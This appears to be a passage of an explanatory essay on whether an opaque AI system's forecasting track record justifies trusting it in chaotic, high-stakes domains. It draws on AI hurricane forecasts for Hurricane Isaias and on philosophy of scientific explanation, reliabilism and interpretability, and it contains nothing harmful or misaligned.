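# Whether Predictive Accuracy Without Mechanistic Understanding Is Enough to Trust Learned AI Systems in Chaotic, High-Stakes Domains

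## What does it mean to trust a predictor that nobody fully understands?

Learned systems are computer models that get their rules for turning inputs into outputs by fitting data, rather than having a designer write them. Since the early 2020s, some of them have forecast the weather more accurately, on many standard measures, than models that solve the equations of physics, but nobody can fully explain how they compute their answers. The atmosphere is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in its starting state grow until they dominate the outcome, and governments act on weather forecasts when lives are at risk. People therefore disagree about whether a record of accurate prediction is reason enough to rely on such a system, or whether somebody must first understand how it works. The same dispute arises in medicine and other fields, but it is easiest to study in weather forecasting, where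 every prediction can be checked against the outcome within days.

Hurricane Isaias, which struck the US Gulf coast in October 2026, is an example. On the morning of October 8, less than two days before landfall, physics-based models predicted a track further west than AI models did. To set the official track, the forecaster on duty relied on the average of many runs of a Google DeepMind model and a corrected consensus of several models, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026). The forecaster cited their record as the year's best track guidance. Florida's governor ordered evacuations in seven counties, and Alabama's governor ordered visitors off parts of the coast, according to ABC News' *Hurricane Isaias prompts evacuation orders for Florida, Alabama counties* (2026).

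Isaias made landfall near Destin, in the Florida Panhandle. A week later, Lowry (2026) published preliminary forecast comparisons in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*. Three days before landfall, the DeepMind model had predicted its timing to within a few hours. The main European and American physics-based systems had predicted landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late, so a county that relied on them would have expected at least one more day to prepare than it had.

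Yet the developers cannot fully explain why their model does so well. It works on a grid with points 28 km apart, far coarser than specialists had thought necessary for predicting a cyclone's strength. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the announcement of the model's public release, calls the source of its accuracy at that resolution an open research question. Lowry, a meteorologist who has advised the hurricane center, told Meszaros in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), "We don't know why they might get a forecast right." He added that forecasters also don't know why the models might get one wrong.

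### Understanding the weather and understanding the model

The phrase "mechanistic understanding" can mean two different things. Understanding the phenomenon means knowing the causes and laws that govern the system being predicted, here the atmosphere. Understanding the model means knowing how the learned system gets from its inputs to its predictions.

The hurricane center understood much of what was steering Isaias. In its discussion of the storm, it attributed the expected turn to the north to a ridge of high pressure building westward from the Bahamas and a trough deepening over east Texas, and any meteorologist can check that account against the charts. But the account does not explain why the DeepMind model put the storm so far east, because the physics-based models contain the same steering physics and put it further west.

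People can understand a phenomenon without understanding the model that predicts it, or the model without the phenomenon. An astronomer who computes an eclipse from Newton's laws understands both, because the laws explain why the Moon's shadow falls where it does and every line of the calculation can be inspected. Babylonian astronomers understood only their model, a rule that eclipses recur after 223 lunar months, or a little over 18 years. Anyone who can add can follow the rule, but the Babylonians could not correctly explain why it works. With GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind weather model, we understand the phenomenon better than the model. Textbooks explain the physics of the atmosphere, but *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) describes the way such models perform their computations as "largely unknown". Both kinds of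 understanding can also be missing, as with a neural network that warns of epileptic seizures from brain recordings. Neurologists cannot fully explain why a seizure starts when it does, or what the network has detected.

The difference between the weather case and the seizure case matters in practice because someone who understands a phenomenon can check an opaque model's output without looking inside the model. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau and Renard, 2026) does this for tropical cyclones by examining whether AI forecasts preserve the relationship between a storm's winds and its central pressure. A neurologist has fewer such checks for seizure predictions.

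A system is opaque when its users do not or cannot know its relevant computational steps. Even a published model can be opaque: Google DeepMind has released the code and weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of its cyclone model, but someone could read all the weights and still not know what they jointly do. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish two kinds of opacity. Prediction opacity is ignorance of which real-world patterns the trained network encodes. Learning opacity is ignorance of how training produced that network, which they attribute partly to training's sensitivity to the data and to its random starting weights. Prediction opacity is the more pressing problem for a forecaster deciding whether to believe tonight's predicted storm track.

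### How the two kinds of forecast model work

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the wind, temperature, pressure and moisture in each. The equations of motion and the conservation of mass and energy determine how these values change, and a computer solves the equations in short time steps. If the boxes are 31 km across, a thunderstorm a few kilometres wide is too small for the model to represent directly, so programmers add a formula, called a parameterization, that estimates from the box's average conditions how much heat and rain such storms would produce. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, describe these formulas as the leading source of structural uncertainty in physics-based models. Even a physics-based model, then, does not rest entirely on known physical laws. But a person wrote each formula, and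 another person can find it, change it and see how the results differ.

AI weather models are trained on an archive of complete global weather maps. Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave large gaps, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) fills by a process called reanalysis. It runs one fixed version of its physics-based model over past decades and combines the model's forecasts with the observations from each 12-hour window. *GraphCast* (2022) describes the resulting archive, ERA5, as holding hundreds of variables for every hour since 1959 on a quarter-degree grid. Developers commonly use the roughly 40 years since 1979, which at four maps a day gives about 58,000 snapshots of the global atmosphere.

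Lowry told Meszaros that AI models do not use the governing equations of the atmosphere. That is true of their forecasting step, but the maps they learn from are partly the output of a physics-based model, so a good deal of physics reaches them indirectly.

The next stage is to learn a map from one snapshot to a later one. Write x(t) for the full state of the atmosphere at time t. The network computes

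x(t + Δt) = f(x(t); w),

where the time step Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours and w stands for the weights, of which GraphCast has 36.7 million. Training begins with arbitrary weights. The network receives a snapshot from the archive and produces a guess at the next one; a loss function measures how far the guess lies from the real next snapshot, for instance by the average squared difference; and an algorithm nudges the weights in the direction that shrinks the loss. This repeats over the whole archive many times. The developers then check the network on years that they held back. While developing *GenCast* (2023), for example, they trained on 1979 to 2017 and validated on 2018.

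For a longer forecast, the computer feeds the network's output back in as its next input. The DeepMind cyclone model that ran in the 2025 season forecasts six hours ahead at a time, according to *WeatherNext Cyclones*, a page on the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face. A 15-day forecast therefore takes 60 passes, and all but the first start from the network's own previous prediction, including its errors. The developers also trained this model on records of nearly 5,000 historical storms, which most AI weather models don't use.

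Training on large-scale maps builds the average effect of small storms into the network's weights, even though the network contains no formula for thunderstorms. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call this an implicit parameterization and argue that it is a major reason for the models' surprising accuracy. It also shows how opaque the models are, since no engineer can identify which weights account for the effect of thunderstorms.

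### From many forecasts to a probability

A single forecast doesn't show how uncertain it is, so forecasters run an ensemble, a set of forecasts meant to represent the range of possible outcomes. In a physics-based ensemble, the members start from slightly different estimates of the present weather, all compatible with the observations. An AI ensemble may do the same, or may feed random numbers into the network so that each run produces a different plausible future. If 220 of 1,000 members bring hurricane-force winds to Pensacola, the raw forecast probability there is 22%.

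Because a learned model takes little compute to run, its ensembles can be large. Google DeepMind went from 50 members in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026. Suppose an outcome such as sudden intensification has a 1% chance in each member. An ensemble of 50 independent members will miss it about 60% of the time (0.99 to the power of 50 is 0.61), whereas among 1,000 members it should appear about ten times. However, a larger ensemble does not correct an error that all its members share, such as a tendency to make every storm too weak.

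### Accuracy, calibration and distribution shift

Predictive accuracy is how close a system's predictions come to what happens, measured by a stated score on stated cases. One such score is the distance between a storm's predicted track and its landfall. The official track of October 8 ran north along longitude 87.6° west, and Isaias made landfall roughly 100 km east of that line. Over many storms, different scores can rank the same models differently. If model A misses four storms by 50, 50, 50 and 250 km, and model B misses each by 110 km, model A has the lower average error, 100 km against 110 km. But model B has the lower root-mean-square error, 110 km against 132 km, because that score squares the misses before averaging and so gives large ones more weight. Which model is more accurate therefore depends on how bad a 250 km miss is.

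Probabilities need a different test. A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies: of 100 occasions on which it gives a 30% chance of hurricane-force wind, about 30 should bring such wind. If 45 do, the system has understated the risk. But where one day in ten is wet, a forecaster who announces a 10% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated and still doesn't help anyone choose a dry day. Cyclone forecasts show that a system can also be informative but poorly calibrated. Chalumeau and Renard found that DeepMind's model had better probabilistic scores for storm location than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in 90% of the 2025 storms they evaluated, yet they list ensemble spread, the disagreement among members, as a remaining weakness of AI models. If the spread is too small, the ensemble understates the uncertainty in its forecast.

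Both qualities are relative to a set of cases, and the cases can change. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. Suppose developers test a model on 500 ordinary hurricanes, with an average wind error of 8 knots, and 5 extreme ones, with an average error of 35 knots. The overall average error is 8.3 knots, which barely reflects the extreme storms. If half the storms in a later season are extreme, the unchanged model's average error will be 21.5 knots.

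### Trust as justified reliance

Trust here means justified reliance on a predictor for a given use. Feeling confident in a forecast is not enough, because people can feel confident for bad reasons. The definition has to include the use because the same prediction may justify one decision but not another.

The harm from a wrong prediction depends on how the prediction is used. Suppose a county can evacuate for $20 million, which would prevent $1 billion in losses if a hurricane struck. Evacuating is worth it when the probability of a strike exceeds 20 million divided by 1 billion, or 2%. A beach café that loses $1,000 by closing and $2,000 by being caught open should close only above 50%. If the model gives a 1% chance of a strike when the true frequency is 4%, the café correctly stays open despite the error. But the county fails to evacuate, accepting an expected loss of $40 million to save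 $20 million. The county's use is high-stakes because a wrong prediction loses far more than the precaution would have cost, and the loss is hard or impossible to undo. Real evacuation decisions also involve deaths, which are hard to express in dollars, but the same reasoning applies. The higher the stakes, the more the decision depends on small probabilities, which are the hardest to check because the events are rare.

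Whether reliance on a model is justified also depends on the available alternative. Rejecting the DeepMind track for Isaias because the model was opaque would have meant giving more weight to forecasts that turned out to be a day late. But Michael Brennan, the hurricane center's director, told Meszaros that the model predicted the storm's strength less well than the center's own blended forecast did. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, report that AI weather models persistently tend to underestimate the strength of cyclones. Google DeepMind, by contrast, reports that its cyclone model gained about a day of lead time on intensity for storms of 2023 and 2024. These findings are compatible, because DeepMind's test compared its model with other individual models, while the center's blend draws on the best of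 them and on human judgment. A forecaster could therefore reasonably rely on the model more for Isaias's track than for its strength.

Trust also depends on whether mistakes can be corrected in time. The hurricane center updates its forecasts every six hours, and aircraft measure the storm in between, so there are about eight chances to catch an error made two days before landfall. But if clearing a barrier island takes a day, a correction in the last 24 hours comes too late for the people on it. When a surgeon removes an organ because of a model's diagnosis, a later correction cannot undo the operation.

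## Does reliable prediction require explanation?

Forecasters relied on the DeepMind model's track for Isaias although nobody could explain how the model had produced it. This is hard to reconcile with the leading account of explanation in the philosophy of science in the 1950s, according to which a scientific prediction is an explanation given before the event instead of after it.

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, set out that account, which philosophers call the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means "involving laws"). To explain an event, in their view, is to deduce a description of it from particular conditions and general laws:

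C₁, …, Cₖ (the conditions that held)
L₁, …, Lᵣ (the general laws)
Therefore E (the event).

One of Hempel and Oppenheim's examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water, where the mercury drops briefly and then rises. The conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and is in hot water. The laws are that glass and mercury expand when heated, mercury much more than glass, and that glass conducts heat slowly. It follows that the tube widens before the mercury warms, so the level dips and then climbs. They required that the event follow logically from the premises, that the deduction need the laws, and that the premises be testable and true.

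The same argument is an explanation if someone makes it after the event and a prediction if someone makes it before. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is fully adequate only if someone could have used it to predict the event. A burst tyre therefore does not fully explain why a car overturned, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone.

Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a history of the debate that followed, splits this "symmetry thesis" into the claim that every explanation could have served as a prediction and the claim that every prediction could serve as an explanation. The second claim matters most for learned systems.

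The barometer is the standard counterexample to Hempel and Oppenheim's account of explanation. Suppose a storm always follows a sharp fall in the reading. Then anyone can deduce the storm from the reading and this law, and the deduction meets all of the account's requirements. But the reading doesn't explain the storm, since a change in the atmosphere causes both. A similar problem arises with a flagpole. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, and a surveyor can deduce either length from the other. The pole's height explains the shadow's length, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall.

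Salmon also gives a simpler example that involves no law. Someone who has eaten several tasteless figs from a tree warns a friend that the next one will be tasteless too. That is a reasonable prediction, and a learned system that generalizes from past cases is more like the fig-eater than like the physicist explaining the thermometer.

The claim that every explanation could have been a prediction also faces counterexamples, though these are more contested. In 1959 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that evolutionary biology can explain what has evolved but cannot predict what will evolve. A biologist may explain a bird's thick beak by the hard seeds its ancestors ate, but nobody watching those ancestors could have foreseen which mutations would arise. Scriven's other example was paresis, a late form of syphilis that develops in about 25% of people with untreated syphilis and in nobody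 else. Untreated syphilis explains why a patient has paresis, yet the best prediction for any one untreated patient is that paresis won't develop.

Salmon replies that these cases count only against explanations that rest on statistical laws. When an event follows deductively from the premises, we could always have used them to predict it. Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, objects that evolutionary theory does make predictions, for instance about which fossils lie in rocks of a given age. Both replies are right, but neither restores the original claim. Predicting where a fossil will turn up is different from predicting that the animal would evolve. According to Cleland, in *Prediction & explanation in historical natural science*, scientists also often accept hypotheses about particular past events without any successful predictions.

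### The case for caring only about prediction

If a theory can predict without explaining, one response is to require only prediction. Instrumentalism is the view that a theory is a tool for predicting observations and that we need not ask whether it describes what causes them.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave a historical argument that reliable prediction does not require explanation in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). He observed that physicists repeatedly discard their explanations but retain the mathematics. Descartes derived the law of refraction from a picture of light as pressure in a subtle matter that fills space. Nobody believes in that matter now, but lens designers still use the law. If the law's reliability had depended on the explanation, physicists would have had to discard both. Duhem was only partly an instrumentalist, since he also thought that a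 theory that correctly predicts new effects probably reflects real relations among things.

The economist Milton Friedman applied a similar standard to his own field in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that economists should judge a hypothesis by its predictions about the phenomena it is meant to cover, however unrealistic its assumptions. He suggested that the leaves on a tree lie roughly where they would if each leaf sought out the most sunlight. Leaves don't actually do this, but the hypothesis still predicts that they will grow more thickly on the sunny side. He also discussed the formula for a falling body, s = ½gt², which assumes a vacuum. It works well for a ball dropped from a roof but badly for a feather. Friedman conceded that a useful hypothesis must come with a statement of the circumstances in which it works, so an instrumentalist needs some way of finding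 out what those circumstances are.

In statistics, Leo Breiman made the same distinction in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). Statisticians in the "data modelling" culture assume a form for the process that generated the data, such as a straight line plus random noise, and treat the fitted numbers as facts about nature. Those in the "algorithmic modelling" culture treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts new cases. Breiman, who invented the widely used random forest algorithm, favoured the algorithmic culture. His best argument was that the fitted numbers describe the assumed model, so if the model predicts poorly, there is little reason to think they describe nature. Several models may also fit the same data about equally well but differ on which variables matter, so a model that is easy to understand may give people a false understanding of the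 process.

Galit Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) adds a result that surprises many people: a model that leaves out a real cause can predict better than one that includes it. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance of the estimate.

Noise is the scatter that no model can remove, bias is error from a wrong model, and estimation variance is error from fitting the model to limited data. Suppose a south-facing slope raises a farm's yield by 1 unit above a known average, a north-facing slope lowers it by 1 unit, and everything else scatters yields with a variance of 100. If a statistician estimates the slope's effect from 25 farms, the estimate has a variance of 100/25 = 4, and predictions that use it have an expected squared error of 100 + 4 = 104. A false model that ignores slope is off by 1 unit on every farm's expected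 yield but has nothing to estimate, so it predicts better, with an expected squared error of 100 + 1² = 101. With 400 farms, the estimate's variance falls to 0.25, which lowers the true model's expected squared error to 100.25, below the false model's 101.

A scientist who wants the best predictions and one who wants the true causes may have good reason to choose different models for the same data. But the rival model would not help a farmer decide which slope to buy.

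### Why the planets and the tides were predictable

In *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science*, the physicist Sanjuán (2020) uses Ptolemy's model of the planets to show that people can predict without knowing why their method works. In the second century CE, Ptolemy placed the Earth at rest and described each planet as moving around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moved around a larger one, the deferent. Astronomers predicted planetary positions this way for some 1,400 years.

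We now know why it worked. The direction in which an observer on Earth sees Mars depends on a difference between two positions:

Mars from Earth = Mars from Sun − Earth from Sun.

Both positions on the right trace near-circles over time, so the observer sees one circular motion combined with another. Ptolemy's deferent for Mars corresponded to the orbit of Mars, and his epicycle corresponded to the orbit of the Earth, so his model accounted for the Earth's motion even though he didn't know that the Earth moved.

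Ptolemy's model of the Moon predicted well only the quantity he had fitted, which was the Moon's direction in the sky. The model also brought the half-moon so near the Earth that it should look almost twice as wide as the full moon, and anyone can see that it doesn't. An astronomer who checked only the predicted directions would never have found the error.

Tide tables combine some causal knowledge with a good deal of ignorance. Long before Newton, as Salmon notes, mariners knew that the tides follow the position and phase of the Moon, but they had no idea what connected the two. Since the 1860s, hydrographers have used the harmonic method, which treats the height of the water at a port as a sum of waves:

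h(t) = h₀ + A₁cos(ω₁t + φ₁) + A₂cos(ω₂t + φ₂) + …

The frequencies ω come from astronomy. The main lunar tide repeats about every 12.42 hours and the main solar tide every 12 hours. The heights A and the timings φ come from past measurements at the port. If the lunar tide there raises the water by 2 metres and the solar tide by 0.7, high water is 2.7 metres above average when they coincide and 1.3 metres above average when they oppose each other, in a cycle of about 14.8 days. Forecasters don't need to work out how the local seabed delays or amplifies the tide, because the measurements already include its effect. Allied planners trusted calculations of this kind when they timed the Normandy landings in 1944.

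Both methods worked because real causes kept producing a stable pattern and the formulas matched it. So reliable prediction seems to require that an explanation for its success exists, but the person making the prediction does not need to know it.

### What an explanation adds

The philosopher James Woodward offers an account of explanation that handles the old counterexamples well. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he argues that to explain an outcome is to show how it would have differed if conditions had been different. The relevant differences are interventions, meaning changes to one factor that can affect the outcome only through that factor. Saw 2 metres off the flagpole and, with the sun at 45 degrees, the shadow shortens by 2 metres. Shorten the shadow with a lamp and the pole stays as it was. The barometer fails the same test. The probability of a storm is high given that the reading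 is low, but if someone forces the needle down, the probability of a storm remains what it was before:

P(storm | someone sets the reading low) = P(storm).

According to Woodward, a relationship can explain if it holds under some range of interventions, even if it breaks down outside that range. He therefore does not require laws without exceptions.

A tide table predicts the tides in a harbour without explaining them. If a port authority dredges the harbour, the table's heights and times may no longer be right, and the table gives no way to work out the new ones. An engineer who understands how water moves through the harbour can estimate them before the dredging starts.

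Friedman's instrumentalism is closer to Woodward's account of explanation than it looks. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Milton Friedman’s Methodology Essay* (Conjectures and Refutations, 2020), Friedman says economics should correctly predict "the consequences of any change in circumstances". These predictions include answers to Woodward's what-if questions, so an economist who could make all of them would already have most of what Woodward means by an explanation.

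A hurricane forecaster cannot change the storm. The forecaster needs to know what will happen, and for that purpose the barometer's correlation with storms is as useful as a cause. Explanation may therefore seem unnecessary for trusting a forecast, even if it is needed for understanding the storm.

But conditions also change when nobody intervenes on the thing predicted. A barometer carried 250 metres up a hill reads about 30 hectopascals lower, a fall as large as a severe storm might cause. Someone who knew only that falling readings are correlated with storms would expect a storm. Knowing that a barometer measures the weight of the air above it would lead them to expect the fall and ignore it. Explanation therefore bears on trust, mainly by helping people judge where a reliable pattern will stop holding.

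Explanation isn't the only way to learn when a prediction is unreliable. A sailor with no theory of air pressure could learn from a few false alarms not to trust a barometer on a hill. Explanations can also mislead. Astronomers used Newton's law of gravitation to infer an unseen planet from deviations in Uranus's orbit, and in 1846 they found Neptune. The same reasoning led them to postulate a planet called Vulcan to account for deviations in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan does not exist, and the anomaly was resolved only when Einstein replaced Newton's law. Douglas also cites the philosopher J. D. Trout's warning that a feeling of understanding can come from overconfidence and hindsight.

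She herself proposes that explanations are useful in science when they help people derive new predictions, which they can then test. This seems the best answer to the question about trust. An explanation gives no reason to rely on a model if it only makes a forecaster feel comfortable, but it is valuable if it leads to a test the model might fail. For example, Chalumeau and Renard used knowledge of how storms work to check the winds and pressure of forecast cyclones.

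### What philosophers say about machine learning

Sanjuán argues that prediction and understanding are different achievements and that science needs both. Writing before the current AI weather models existed, he already granted that learned systems could predict chaotic processes impressively from data alone. But in his view, they did not reduce a complicated phenomenon to a simple set of rules. He gives a central role to nonlinear dynamics, the mathematics of systems whose responses are not proportional to their causes. This makes sense on Woodward's account, because answering what-if questions requires knowing how a system's possible paths depend on its starting point and parameters. Dynamical systems theory describes that dependence, while a single forecast gives only one path that the atmosphere might take.

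A mathematician can know the exact equations of a chaotic system and prove that forecasts of its distant future must fail. This is surely a kind of understanding, so Sanjuán goes too far in also suggesting that people cannot understand what they cannot predict.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan argues that scientists can learn about a phenomenon from a model whose workings they don't know. She thinks the main obstacle is what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Her first example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind, and the board ended up segregated. The model is completely transparent, but on its own it shows only how mild preferences could segregate a city. Showing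 that they did so in a real city requires evidence about why people move house.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless. Doctors already have extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance with cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another, Deep Patient, was trained on the records of about 700,000 patients to predict 78 diseases. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, the frequency of the tests did little to distinguish the patients who would develop it. Sullivan infers that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions instead of the disease. The third network predicted sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites, and with five pictures per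 person it reached an accuracy score of 91% for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory about prenatal hormones, although they acknowledged that many of the features it used reflected grooming and how people pose for such pictures. Sullivan concludes that opacity cannot explain why the networks differ in the understanding they provide, since all three are equally opaque.

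The comparison is persuasive, but it doesn't show that knowledge of the model is irrelevant. Sullivan accepts that people could learn little from a model if they knew only its inputs and outputs. She also relies on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. They can reveal, for example, that a network tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Evidence about the link sometimes has to come from examining the model.

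The philosopher Florian Boge sees more of a problem in the networks themselves. He calls them instrumental, meaning that their parts need not stand for anything in order for the network to predict. The weights of a neural network have no assigned meanings, unlike the numbers in the equation for a swinging pendulum, where one stands for friction and another for the frequency of the swing. Boge also holds that networks are opaque in two ways, similar to Stein and Raidl's learning opacity and prediction opacity.

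He argues that researchers can investigate what a network has learned without knowing how it learned it. In 2018, for example, Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek trained networks to recognize signs of a hypothetical new particle in simulated data. They then removed the information about one physical quantity at a time and retrained the networks. In one version of the test, removing the particle's mass alone destroyed the network's ability to find it. In another, the network kept some of its ability until the researchers also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles flew off. The researchers could therefore tell what information the network had been using without tracing its weights.

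Some of the disagreement among these authors is only apparent. Sanjuán and Breiman can agree on how accurate a model is and still differ over what science is for, and settling that difference would not help a county decide whether to evacuate. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, illustrates the point with cancer research. A model that sorts tumours into molecular types may be too complex for biologists to use to explain how the cancer develops. But they can still check its classes against clinical and laboratory measurements, so its opacity prevents explanation but not classification. Ratti also worries that the availability of such models may push biologists towards the questions that prediction can answer and away from the search for mechanisms, a risk that instrumentalists tend to overlook.

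Sullivan and Boge also disagree less than they first appear to, and Boge says that his analysis is compatible with hers. Both think that scientists can learn from an opaque network if they know what its inputs and outputs represent and have good background theory. They disagree about cases where that theory is missing. Suppose a network flags a group of particle collisions that fits no known theory. Sullivan would have physicists gather evidence linking the group to something in nature. Boge would reply that the physicists may not yet have the concepts to say what to look for. This problem is smaller in weather forecasting than in seizure prediction, because the inputs and outputs of a weather model are familiar quantities such as wind and pressure.

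## Can a track record alone justify relying on an opaque system?

A weather forecaster who knows what a model's inputs and outputs represent must still decide whether to believe the outputs. If nobody can follow the computation in between, the obvious reason to believe tonight's forecast is that earlier ones were accurate. Philosophers debated whether that is enough long before AI weather models existed, because computer simulations raised the same worry.

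### What makes a process opaque

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the steps that bear on whether its result deserves belief. It is essentially opaque if the person, given human limits, could never know them all. According to *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018), a process can be opaque because a person has no access to its steps, or because the person has access but cannot check them all. Checking a single multiplication for each of GraphCast's 36.7 million weights, at one per second without sleep, would take a person about 14 months, and the network reuses those weights at thousands of points on the globe.

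Even after finishing, that person might not know why the forecast came out as it did. Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) summarizes. Functional transparency is knowing how the algorithm works as a whole, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including its hardware and input data. Published code and weights make a weather model's structure largely transparent. A log showing that a satellite file was missing one night adds some run transparency, but forecasters still lack functional transparency.

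Companies can also keep a system's workings secret, which *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) calls deliberate opacity. A court can end this secrecy by ordering disclosure, but disclosure doesn't make a network's weights understandable.

### The reliabilist argument

According to Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that formed it tends to produce true beliefs. A person with good eyesight is justified in believing that a bus is coming without knowing any optics. Durán and Formanek applied this idea to simulations under the name "computational reliabilism", and Durán later extended it to machine learning. The argument runs roughly as follows:

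1. A belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs.
2. Accepting the outputs of a computer system can be such a process.
3. People can find out whether a system is reliable by testing it and examining how others built and used it, without following its internal steps.
4. Evidence of this kind shows that system S is reliable for use U.
5. Therefore people are justified in believing S's outputs in use U, even if S is opaque.

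Most of the dispute concerns the evidence for reliability, of which Durán and Formanek list four sources. The first is verification and validation, which check that a program solves its equations correctly and that its results match the world. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether differently built models agree. For this they cite a comparison of two epidemic simulations, one that represented individual Italians and another that moved whole populations around a grid. The third is the history of successful and failed implementations. The fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic.

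So even the best-known philosophical defence of opaque systems does not rest on a track record alone. Durán (2025) makes this explicit in *Beyond transparency*, where he prefers to define reliability as a propensity, meaning how often a system would be right over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not arisen. In Goldman's example, a bad espresso machine can make one good cup by luck, and that cup is weak evidence that the next will be good. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, a 2024 paper, describes Durán's theory as frequentist, but that is not the definition he prefers.

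Durán's main example of accuracy without justification is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on about 1,850 identity photographs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had apparently found a real pattern in the photographs. But the pattern may have had nothing to do with crime. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who teach a course on misleading uses of data, have suggested that the network was detecting smiles, since the two groups' photographs came from different sources.

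Durán objects that the network that identifies criminals from photographs of faces has no connection with what scientists know about crime, which depends on laws and social conditions. A strict reliabilist might reply that the lack of a theory wouldn't matter if the network really were right 95% of the time. It seems better to treat that lack as evidence about reliability, because if we know of no reason why faces would reveal criminality, we have little reason to expect the network to be as accurate on new photographs.

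Reliabilism also faces a regress. In Goldman's version, a person can be justified in a belief without knowing that the process that produced it is reliable. Durán and Formanek ask for more, because scientists also have to defend the methods they use to test reliability, but they admit they cannot say where the chain of justification ends. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) makes the more modest claim that reliability gives people defeasible reasons to use a system's outputs when they act and deliberate further. For example, a hurricane forecaster may start from a model's predicted track and abandon it when an aircraft finds the storm elsewhere.

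Grote, Genin and Sullivan object in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that appeals to expert practice assume a field already has settled standards for using such systems. In criminal justice, people still dispute how much weight a judge should give to an algorithm's risk estimate, so a theory that appeals to expert practice may presuppose the guidance it is supposed to provide. Weather forecasting has less of this problem because forecasters were scoring their predictions against outcomes long before they used neural networks.

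### Medicine's unexplained remedies

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it works, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilizes mood. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used such cases to argue against requiring explanations from medical AI. In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski reconstruct his argument as follows. Knowledge of drugs often consists of associations with little theory behind them and no known mechanism, yet randomized trials can establish that a drug works. Learned systems have the same shortcomings, so careful testing should be able to justify relying on them too.

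London adds that plausible mechanisms have misled doctors. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the chest muscles, on the theory that taking more tissue would prevent recurrence. Trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked as well. London calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate systems a "lethal prejudice".

In 2020, Maya Krishnan argued against demanding interpretability, partly because she thought the word had no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. She also argued that people want interpretability as a means to other goals, which they can often reach in other ways. For instance, a bank can check whether its lending model discriminates by comparing the model's decisions and errors across groups of applicants. According to Grote and colleagues, she makes exceptions for scientific discovery and public trust.

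The comparison with drugs is sound but incomplete, because a drug trial produces more than a success rate. Ratti and Zuchowski point out that drug development also establishes the dose, the timing, the suitable patients and the limits beyond which the drug stops being useful. A doctor can then judge whether a new patient resembles the people in the trials. Ratti and Zuchowski propose collecting equivalent information for learned systems, such as where the training data came from and which users and equipment the system requires.

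Such trials are feasible. Ratti and Zuchowski describe one in which researchers assigned 80,033 women having mammograms either to two human readers or to one human reader supported by AI. Initial results showed similar rates of cancer detection, with much less work for the radiologists. These results are good evidence for using the system in similar screening programmes, even if no one can explain its readings.

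### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects the idea that people must choose between accuracy and understanding. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that people should use an understandable model from the start instead of building an opaque one and adding a second model to explain it. If the explanation matches the opaque model in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the model in the other 10%, and the user may not know which those are. If it matched in every case, it could replace the opaque model.

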